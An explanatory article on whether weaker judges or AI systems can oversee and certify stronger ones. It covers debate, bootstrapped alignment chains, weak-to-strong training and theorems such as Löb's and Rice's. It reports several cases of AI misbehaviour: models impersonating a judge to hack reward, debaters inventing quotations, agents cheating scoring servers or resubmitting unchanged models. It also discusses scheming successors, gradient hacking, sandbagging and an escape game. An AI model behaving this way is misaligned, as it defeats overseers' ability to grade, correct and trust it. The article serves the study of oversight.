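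Developers could also use debate to train models, which puts much more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the trained model's solutions, that model's reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training.

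Adding Bob as a critic largely prevented this.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the known answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

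But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited him to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by taking away its written reasoning, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made no measurable difference, but they had not trained their debaters to win.

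Prover-estimator debate has done worse in practice so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters to play Alice and Bob on questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative exchanges rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that the models' size is not the only cause, since rules that reward honesty in theory may still be hard to learn from. They may be right, but an experiment with such small models is weak evidence about the behavior of much larger ones.

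### Which assumptions can people test?

Debate works only if the judge is right about the small question at the end. People can test this without trusting the debaters by giving judges small questions with known answers, along with misleading arguments about them. A good average score is not enough, because even if a judge is wrong about only 1% of small questions, a dishonest debater will try to steer the debate towards one of them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, which would make this steering easier. Testers should therefore search for questions that judges get wrong, as a dishonest debater would.

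It is harder to test whether the debaters are opponents. In the experiments by Carro's and Kenton's teams, the same model played both sides, so Bob may have shared some of Alice's blind spots. People can measure this by checking whether Bob catches mistakes by Alice that someone found without Bob's help. But this can't rule out deliberate cooperation, because Bob might recognise the test and stay silent only outside tests.

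Li and colleagues' protocol offers a way to avoid relying on Bob. An honest Bob only has to calculate how fragile Alice's argument is and pick parts of it at random, so ordinary software could do his job when the argument has a simple, explicit structure. People would still have to check that the parts support the conclusion. They would also have to watch for aims unrelated to winning, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can still leak information through the transcript.

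The claim that honesty is the best strategy is partly mathematical, and people can check the proof without running a debate. Three researchers who later joined the paper on prover-estimator debate found and fixed a mistake in an early version of its main theorem. The proof doesn't show whether training produces honest debaters. Researchers can measure this on problems with known answers, as Kenton's team did, but people most want to use debate where nobody knows the answer. Researchers could at least hold debates about questions that events will soon settle, such as whether the payroll program will pay anybody the wrong amount next month.

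## Can a trusted weaker system vouch for a stronger one?

In the debate experiments, the judge stayed weaker than the systems it judged. Some researchers hope to strengthen the judge instead. People would check an AI system about as capable as themselves, that system would check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to systems that no person could assess. The plan has the form of a proof by induction:

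1. People can verify the first system.
2. Any verified system can verify a slightly stronger successor.
3. So a trustworthy checker can verify every system in the chain, however far it surpasses people.

OpenAI adopted a version of this in 2023. Its "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" that would help to align stronger systems, meaning get them to do what people want. The team later collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts, but Leike, now at Anthropic, still favours the approach. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that the model must be as good as people at alignment research and aligned enough for people to trust it "more than ourselves to do this research well".

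Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research calls the hand-off "passing the buck" to AI. By his standard, the AI agents must be as capable as the human experts they replace and at least as trustworthy, which means that their behaviour in tests must be representative of their behaviour in use. Meeting this standard would make the hand-off no riskier than leaving people in charge, but it wouldn't make it safe.

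### What the first system has to prove

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) sets out the induction to criticise it. It starts with an Agent 0 that is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 provides the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each agent can do the research needed to align the next if the gap in ability between them is small.

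This chain requires good judgment as well as honesty. An honest Agent 1 that judges its successors badly could approve a scheming Agent 2. So before relying on Agent 1, people need evidence that its safety research will be good, or at least that someone will be able to tell whether it is.

People can get that evidence only on tasks they can grade. They can check whether an experiment's code runs, but it is much harder to judge whether a result on a small model applies to a large one. On such questions, expert opinion can be wrong for decades. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. That delay did little harm, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may find out only after they have deployed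 it.

In January 2026, Leike acknowledged that Anthropic had made little progress in 2025 on research tasks that are this hard to grade. He thought the plan could work anyway, because researchers can measure progress in many areas of alignment and can read and understand what a human-level researcher does. He also described the work at that time as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still follow what models produced. By November, Claude had helped to find the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could read in full. A kernel could check that proof, but no equivalent exists for checking a report that a new model is honest.

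There is also no agreed test for whether Agent 0 is ready to do alignment research. When Transformer asked alignment researchers how they decide whether a system is ready, they knew of no standard benchmark or checklist.

### When the next system differs in kind

A small increase in general ability can produce a new kind of behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues discuss *gradient hacking*, in which a model learns to influence its own training. If Agent 5 is the first model that can do this, all the earlier safety results that assumed no model could do it become unreliable at once.

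This makes a large body of evidence weaker than it looks. Ten papers by Agent 4 that support Agent 5's safety could all rest on that one assumption. If it were false, they would all fail together, just as checkers with the same blind spot miss the same errors.

Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Anyone can understand this mistake once they see it, but a reviewer used to human errors might not check the file names.

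### How failures add up

Even a reliable hand-off process will sometimes fail. If each hand-off has a 98% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and nobody repairs failures, the chance that the chain is still sound after ten hand-offs is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. To keep that chance at 95%, each hand-off would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

Clymer suggests that the chain might repair itself, and compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. After a small nudge, the ball rolls back. Similarly, the agents would notice what the last change broke and fix it. This is only a hypothesis, but the arithmetic shows how much depends on it. The table again assumes 98% reliability, and adds a chance that somebody catches the problem in an untrustworthy system and its successor is trustworthy as a result.

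| Chance of recovery at each hand-off | Sound after 10 hand-offs | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 85% | 72% | 71% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

A careless agent will probably accept help in correcting its successor, but a scheming one has a reason to prevent the correction, so recovery is less likely. Clymer accepts that the main problem people have to solve is detecting or preventing such deception in the early systems.

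### Do smaller steps help?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how well a chain of overseers works in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. In Backdoor Code, for example, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor.

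They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for general ability and estimated how its skill as overseer and as opponent rises with that rating in each game. They then calculated the chance that every overseer in a chain would win when the last opponent was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Even with the best number of steps, that chance was 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. It was 51.7% for Debate, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

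Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer but add more contests it can lose. Whether they help depends on how well an overseer does against an opponent of equal general ability. The next table applies the Elo formula to a 400-point gap, assuming each side gains one point of skill for every point of general ability.

| Overseer's advantage over an equal | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
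|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

In the first row, splitting the gap replaces the overseer's single 9% chance of winning with two 24% chances, and it has to win both. So a developer can't make the plan safe just by making the steps tiny. The task also has to favour the overseer heavily. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from extra general ability than their opponents did, but in Backdoor Code the opponents gained more.

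These percentages show how little protection the chain offers if a successor turns hostile. They don't predict how often bootstrapping would fail, because the researchers instructed the opponents to defeat oversight, whereas the plan aims for successors that don't try to. Engels and colleagues also tested only single contests, assumed that the steps were independent, and used models that are now old.

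### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can also test a friendlier kind of hand-off, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for a system that surpasses them. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% after training by the teacher but could score 80% with perfect training, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%.

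In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do this with two small open models. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 0.23 of the gap. After five more days, and 800 hours of work across all the copies, Claude had recovered 0.97. Its best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which it had seen during the search. The second-best method made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

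A server scored each of Claude's ideas by how well the student then performed, which the researchers could measure because the tasks had known answers. People overseeing a system that surpasses them would often have no such answers. Even with this scoring, some copies cheated. Because the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, one copy told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

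### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

In the later paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. These failures included deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

The grading was fairly thorough. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. A separate program ran the tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. The researchers then checked the methods with a benchmark the agents did not know about, an open-ended audit, and a larger model. On the hidden benchmark, the leading method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of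 the problems, and the agents' best methods beat all of those ideas, although the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to revise.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Another copy of Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, so the count may leave out cheating that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise.

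In those experiments a strong model trained weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also reversed the roles, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of ability (158 against 156). This is the closest experiment yet to a real link in the chain. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

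This impressive result supports the claim that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one. But the assurance about the stronger model came from the audit rather than from Sonnet 5. The audit covered the same ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it provides little evidence about any others. Also, the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

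### Distinctions the weaker system cannot draw

Even an honest and careful overseer can't judge a difference it can't perceive. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) turns this idea into a set of theorems. Grouping together the inputs a system cannot tell apart gives a *partition* of all the inputs it might receive. The system must make the same judgement about every input in a group.

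In Mahran's example, each input is a solution to a mathematics problem, with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible inputs. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups. The judge tests another system by sending it a solution and asking for a reply that the judge can't distinguish from that solution.

| System being tested | Result |
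|---|---|
| Reads the answer and the reasoning | Can pass every time |
| Reads only the answer | Can pass every time |
| Reads only the answer, and mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails on at least one input with a 3 or an 8 |

The judge can detect when a system misses a distinction that the judge can draw, but it can't tell whether a system draws more distinctions than it does or exactly the same ones. If a stronger supervisor flags one of two solutions with the answer 7 as flawed, the judge can't confirm this on its own. Asking the judge to assess its own blind spots doesn't help, because its self-assessment depends on the same distinctions.

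A stronger system can show a weaker one that it can tell two things apart, even if the weaker one can't. A colour-blind person can hold a red ball and a green one, secretly swap them or leave them in place, and ask a friend whether they have moved. A long run of right answers rules out luck, as in the test with shuffled networks, but it doesn't show that the ball the friend calls red is red. In the same way, a weaker system could confirm that a stronger supervisor consistently separates two kinds of solution, but this wouldn't show that the supervisor has labelled them correctly.

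Mahran's argument is considerably weaker when people can check the supervisor's answers later. If the supervisor predicts that one of two similar-looking payroll programs will overpay somebody in April, a clerk can check in April whether it did. In Mahran's terms, the outcome is an additional observer, which helps if it separates cases that existing observers confuse and if the stronger system cannot control what it reports. A long run of correct predictions would then be good evidence that the supervisor is usually right about such programs.

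This doesn't help when the answer arrives too late. A scheming supervisor could be right about every payroll program and lie only about whether its successor is safe, and its payroll record would not reveal the lie. The theorems don't rule out some other approaches. Mahran's judge sees one solution at a time, and might notice a difference if it saw two side by side. Developers can also alter a system instead of only questioning it. Mahran cites experiments by Tice and colleagues in which adding random noise to a model's weights exposed deliberate underperformance. With the noise, models instructed to do badly improved significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

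### Is there a better option?

Supporters usually defend the plan by comparing it with the alternatives. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that if progress speeds up, there are no better options. Each step is also a much smaller task than aligning a superintelligence directly, because it only requires aligning the next model.

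People already trust experts whose work they can't assess, such as surgeons, but it is usually clear within weeks whether a surgeon's patient has recovered, and other surgeons with different training can review the case. A comment on Leike's essay points out that science corrects itself in a similar way, because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related models, did most alignment research, that protection would largely disappear.

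Critics object that the plan gives the hardest part of the problem to systems that nobody has yet shown to be aligned. Carlsmith, who supports automating the research, acknowledges that AI systems capable and empowered enough to help substantially would also be in a position to disempower people, so they would already have to be substantially aligned. A reply to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's earlier proposal, argues that choosing the research that looks best to human reviewers also rewards research that fools them. This objection is strongest where reviewers must rely on their own impressions, and weaker where a hidden test can prove the research wrong.

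The comparison with human oversight also leaves out the option of stopping. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith describes the aim as keeping a developer's most powerful system within the range that the developer knows how to make safe. If Agent 4 can't find a way to align Agent 5 and reports this, the developer can keep using Agent 4. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about Agent 4 sincerely reporting success and being wrong, because then nobody knows to stop. A proof that Agent 5 is safe would remove much of that doubt, but logic limits what a system can prove about a successor as strong as itself.

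## Do incompleteness and undecidability stop AI systems from certifying their equals?

Suppose Agent 4 acts only on what it can prove, and must decide whether to hand its work to Agent 5, which follows the same rule. If Agent 4 requires a proof before it approves a successor, two theorems of logic make it hard to approve Agent 5, even though Agent 5 will never do anything that Agent 4's own standards forbid.

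### What a theory cannot prove about itself

A *theory* is a set of axioms and the rules for deriving theorems from them. "*T* ⊢ φ" means that the theory *T* proves the statement φ, and □φ is the statement in *T*'s own language that expresses this claim. A theory with enough arithmetic can express such claims because we can number its formulas and proofs, which turns "*T* proves φ" into a claim that a number with certain properties exists.

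Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any theory that is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and includes a modest amount of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is more than enough. Such a theory cannot prove its own consistency:

*T* ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1)

Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

If *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

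So *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a limit on a proof system's self-trust. Gödel's theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1, because "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that *T* never proves 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem requires that *T* can form sentences that refer to themselves, and that □ meets three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

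- If *T* ⊢ φ, then *T* ⊢ □φ.
- *T* ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- *T* ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

To prove this, assume that *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, and let ψ be a sentence that *T* proves equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose *T* proves ψ. Then *T* also proves that it proves ψ, by the first condition.
2. *T* also proves "if *T* proves ψ, then φ", because that is equivalent to ψ. Putting the two together, *T* proves φ.
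3. With the help of the other two conditions, *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so *T* ⊢ □ψ → □φ. With the assumption, this gives *T* ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *T* ⊢ ψ, and therefore *T* ⊢ □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, *T* proves φ.

Löb's theorem causes problems for several standard logics of knowledge and belief once their sentences can refer to themselves. The logic S4, for example, has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. By the theorem, such an agent would know every statement, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two replacement logics that avoid this problem.

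A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence in any case. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency, so this is another test that a bad candidate always passes. Among theories with enough arithmetic, only inconsistent ones prove their own consistency.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose Agents 4 and 5 each take an action only if the formal theory *T* proves the action is safe. Before switching on Agent 5, Agent 4 tries to prove that whatever Agent 5 does will be safe.

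1. Agent 5 will do an action *b* only if *T* proves "*b* is safe".
2. To conclude that *b* will be safe, Agent 4 needs *T* to prove "if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only if it already proves that *b* is safe.

Agent 4 would therefore need a proof that every action open to Agent 5 is safe, including emptying the company's bank account. If *T* instead proved the general principle that whatever it proves is true, it would prove every statement, even 0 = 1. Agent 4 relies on *T* whenever it acts, but it can't prove that doing so is wise, and its own rule requires such a proof before it lets Agent 5 rely on *T*.

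A stronger theory can justify trust in a weaker one. Let *T*₀ be PA, and let *T*₁ be PA plus, for each statement φ, the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ". Build *T*₂ from *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₈, but after ten hand-offs the latest agent uses PA and can approve no more. Each successor also has a weaker theory than the agent that built it, the opposite of what builders of increasingly capable systems want.

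According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to get an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed deductive strength. Later researchers looked for arrangements that could be built.

### Ways around the obstacle

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) relies on an assumption about infinite sets to justify trusting a copy of a logic from within that logic. HOL, short for higher-order logic, is the logic of several proof assistants. Fallenstein and Kumar described a copy of HOL, which they call inner HOL, inside HOL itself. In the outer version, they assumed that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining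 a smaller number of smaller sets. A set of this size is large enough to contain a model of everything that inner HOL describes. Inner HOL's theorems are true in that model, and the researchers' software shows that a given statement means the same inside the model as outside it. Outer HOL can then prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because outer HOL makes an assumption that inner HOL lacks. Without that assumption, inner HOL can't do the same for a further copy of itself. Verifying a system that replaces itself three times takes three such cardinals, each larger than the last. Fallenstein and Kumar formulated the requirement so that every version can apply the same rule. A system may install a new version only with a proof that, for every number *t*, if *t* nested cardinals exist, the new version will stay safe through *t* further updates.

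| Version | Further updates to cover | Nested cardinals assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 |
| First update | 2 | 2 |
| Second update | 1 | 1 |
| Third update | 0 | 0 |

Each update reduces both the number of cardinals and the number of updates left to cover, so no version has to switch to a weaker rule. To cover any finite number of updates, people have to assume that such cardinals never run out. That assumption follows from the existence of a still larger *Mahlo cardinal*, which set theorists quite often assume. People therefore have to believe something stronger than the system itself ever uses, and no experiment could test it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked, notes that building the software also raised difficulties that the earlier theory had not made obvious.

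Another way out is to accept a high probability instead of a proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a *logical inductor*, a program that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it each day. One can think of the probabilities as prices, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The program counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. In place of □φ → φ, it has roughly this property:

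P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If a logical inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 90%, it now gives φ a probability of about 90% or more. The exact theorem needs a qualification because of sentences such as "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 80%". If tomorrow's probability will be above 80%, that sentence is false, so an inductor that learns this should not adopt the later probability. The theorem therefore gives the inductor only imprecise information about its later probabilities. For a series of such sentences, its probabilities approach 80%.

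*Logical Induction* (2016) also shows that a logical inductor based on PA comes to assign a high probability to the claim that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from PA. It can do the same for a stronger theory, such as the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC), if that theory is consistent. Gödel's theorem allows this because the inductor's growing confidence comes from experience rather than a proof of consistency, much like a mathematician's confidence in PA.

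This approach's guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they can't show that Agent 4's confidence in Agent 5 is justified by the time Agent 4 has to decide. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their program uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some first results for agents that choose actions by maximising expected utility.

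The logician Dan Willard instead weakened the theory. His *self-verifying* theories can prove their own consistency because they lack some of the arithmetic that Gödel's theorem requires. One version can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. Repeated multiplication quickly produces enormous numbers. For example, starting with 10 and squaring 20 times gives a number with more than a million digits. Gödel's argument encodes proofs about proofs as numbers, and it works only in a theory that can prove such large numbers exist. Willard's theories can't prove this, and they prove consistency only for a restricted style of proof. An agent using one could multiply any particular hours by any particular rate, but it couldn't prove that the product always exists, which most proofs about a payroll program would assume.

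A more practical approach is to prove less about the successor. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a proof assistant that lets a user replace its whole proof checker. The user must first prove that the old checker could prove everything the new one can. This compares the two checkers without proving that either is right. The new checker may be much faster, but it can't prove any new theorems.

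*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. In the simplest version, Agent 5 gives Agent 4 a proof that *b* is safe, and Agent 4 checks it step by step. *T* then proves directly that *b* is safe, so Agent 4 doesn't have to infer that something is true from the fact that *T* proves it. The obstacle arises only when Agent 4 has to approve all of Agent 5's future proofs without seeing them. This arrangement is somewhat slower and more restrictive, because each action has to wait for a check and Agent 5 must not be able to alter the checker.

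### A stronger theory is not a cleverer system

The idea of a successor "as strong as" its predecessor confuses the strength of a theory with the ability of a system. A theory's strength depends on which statements follow from its axioms, however long the proofs are, while a system's ability depends on which proofs it can find in practice. A schoolchild and a great mathematician can both work in Peano arithmetic, and every theorem the mathematician proves there follows from the child's axioms too, even if the child couldn't find the proof.

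Lean's kernel could never have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it could check the 17 million lines that Claude helped to produce, because those lines use only Lean's own axioms. Agent 5 could be a thousand times better than Agent 4 at finding proofs in *T*, and the same small kernel could still check all of them. Conversely, a simple program can be hard to certify. A few pages of code could list every consequence of set theory with a Mahlo cardinal. That program would need no intelligence, but an agent using a weaker theory could not prove that everything on the list is true.

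Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit certification between theories of equal strength, and have little to do with how capable the systems are. They also apply most directly to agents that act only on proofs in a fixed theory, and today's language models don't work that way. The lack of a specification and the size of those models are more immediate obstacles to certifying them.

Gödel's theorem affects con-leche, the kernel that Claude wrote and proved correct. The correctness theorem implies that con-leche never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. The proof of this theorem is written in Lean, and con-leche appears to accept it. If the correctness theorem needed no further assumption, con-leche would have accepted a proof of its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem its rules would be inconsistent. So the correctness theorem has to assume something about set theory that those rules can't prove. Fallenstein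 and Kumar give the same reason why outer HOL must always assume more than inner HOL.

A checker for only part of a theory can avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, but not of all of them together. But a kernel that accepted only part of Lean's logic might have to reject ordinary mathematics.

The extra assumption barely reduces the proof's value. The kernel bugs of 2026 were programming mistakes, such as a missing check, and a mistake that let con-leche accept 0 = 1 would make the theorem false however many large sets exist. Harrison made use of this in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, using HOL Light, an earlier proof assistant with a kernel of only about 400 lines, to verify a detailed, though imperfect, model of that kernel's core. Such a proof should reassure someone worried about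 slips in the code, though it won't reassure someone who doubts set theory.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Gödel's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, while a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what any program can decide about programs in general. Rice's theorem concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on what a program does with its inputs. "Never pays anyone more than £10,000" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. Rice proved that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

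The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a program *R* could always determine whether a program ever pays more than £10,000. For any program *X*, we could write a new program that runs *X* and then, if *X* stops, pays somebody £20,000. The new program pays more than £10,000 exactly when *X* stops, so running *R* on it would reveal whether *X* stops, which contradicts Turing's result. The same proof works for another semantic property if the £20,000 payment is replaced with any behaviour that has the property when a program that never produces an output lacks it, or vice versa.

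The theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every program correctly, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the payment filter that blocks amounts over £10,000. Engineers can also write programs with a proof in mind. The new program in Rice's argument is hard to judge only because it begins by running an arbitrary *X*, and a company can reject such a program. A verifier that is allowed to return "not proved" can be correct every time it gives a definite answer.

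Real computers have limited memory, so one could in principle get around Rice's theorem by checking every state a program can reach. This helps only with very small systems, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Proofs are useful for large finite systems, as they are for infinite ones, because they cover many cases at once.

### Is every tower of AI supervisors unverifiable?

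Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects this distinction between all programs and particular ones. The paper defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction, and claims that undecidability makes it impossible to certify such a system by having other AI systems supervise it.

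In the paper, a safety property *P* is a set of input-output behaviours, and self-modification is a rule, Φ, that turns each program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). A program keeps its status if it is safe and stays safe under Φ, or is unsafe and stays unsafe. The central theorem is that no algorithm can decide which programs keep their status, provided that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, that a program which never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that a further technical condition holds. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same status.

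The paper then considers a *supervisory tower*, in which *M*₁ supervises the AGI *M*₀, *M*₂ supervises *M*₁, and so on. It argues as follows:

1. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only part of the system's behaviour, so it can miss a violation.
2. An adequate supervisor must therefore itself be a self-modifying AGI.
3. No algorithm can certify in advance that such a supervisor will remain correct.
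4. Adding another supervisor only repeats the problem one level up, so every finite tower has an uncertified top.

The third step wrongly applies a result about all programs to a single program. "Undecidable" means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program in an infinite collection. A tower contains particular supervisors, and a proof may settle the question for each of them. The paper's conclusion that a tower has no certified top would require showing that no such proof exists for the supervisor at the top, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that.

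A related gap is that one of the paper's own examples does not support its conclusion that, even if people know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. In this example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ changes each program so that it answers at most the input 0. Every program is therefore unsafe after the change, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. No algorithm can decide, however, whether an arbitrary program was safe before the change.

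The first two steps leave out proof checkers. The paper's weak supervisor is a tester that sees only a program's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. Such a tester can miss a violation, because a program can behave well on those inputs and badly on all the others. A proof checker's kernel, however, reads a proof, and a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The kernel can check such a proof without being able to carry out every computation or modify itself. A tower can therefore end in a kernel, and people then have to trust the kernel's trusted base.

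Gumbau Mezquita concedes that people can check a fixed, finite system at one moment, and that the central theorem "simply does not apply" if designers restrict the system to a small set of permitted changes. The paper presents such restrictions as sacrifices, and an AI that must prove each action safe will indeed have to give up some safe actions because their proofs are too long or too hard to find. The paper also warns that a modified system may act before anyone has finished checking it, but developers can prevent this by making the system wait for the check.

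The argument about testers is stronger for large language models, since most of the evidence about their safety comes from tests on a limited number of inputs. The paper acknowledges, however, that no general theorem can settle whether a particular model is unsafe despite passing its tests.

### Can a system be accurate, trusted and as good as people?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue for a different limit. They define three properties:

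- A system is *accurate* if each answer it gives is correct. It may also answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest case, the system *A* always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. The proof uses a program *G* that queries *A* on whether *G* stops. If *A* returns yes, *G* runs forever, and otherwise *G* stops.

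1. If *A* answered yes, *G* would run forever and the answer would be wrong. So an accurate *A* never answers yes.
2. Since *A* doesn't answer yes, *G* stops.
3. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can follow this proof, and so knows that *G* stops, but *A* can't give that answer.

The result also holds for finite time limits. For any limit of *T* steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a similar program that runs past it. Someone who trusts *A* can prove this in a few lines, but *A* can't report it until it has run for almost *T* steps. They extend the result to other properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever enters a harmful state, and to systems that give probabilities. If *A* always finishes and its probabilities are right to within 0.25, some program provably stops at least 99% of the time, but *A* gives no probability for it.

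The mathematics is sound, but the person's advantage over *A* comes entirely from an extra assumption. The argument proves "if *A* is accurate, then *G* stops", and nothing prevents *A* from proving and stating that too. The person concludes that *G* stops by assuming that *A* is accurate, which the definition of trust allows without proof. If the person is wrong about *A*, the "provably correct solution" may be wrong as well. Similarly, adding to a theory *T* the axiom that *T* is consistent gives a theory that proves more than *T* only because of the added axiom.

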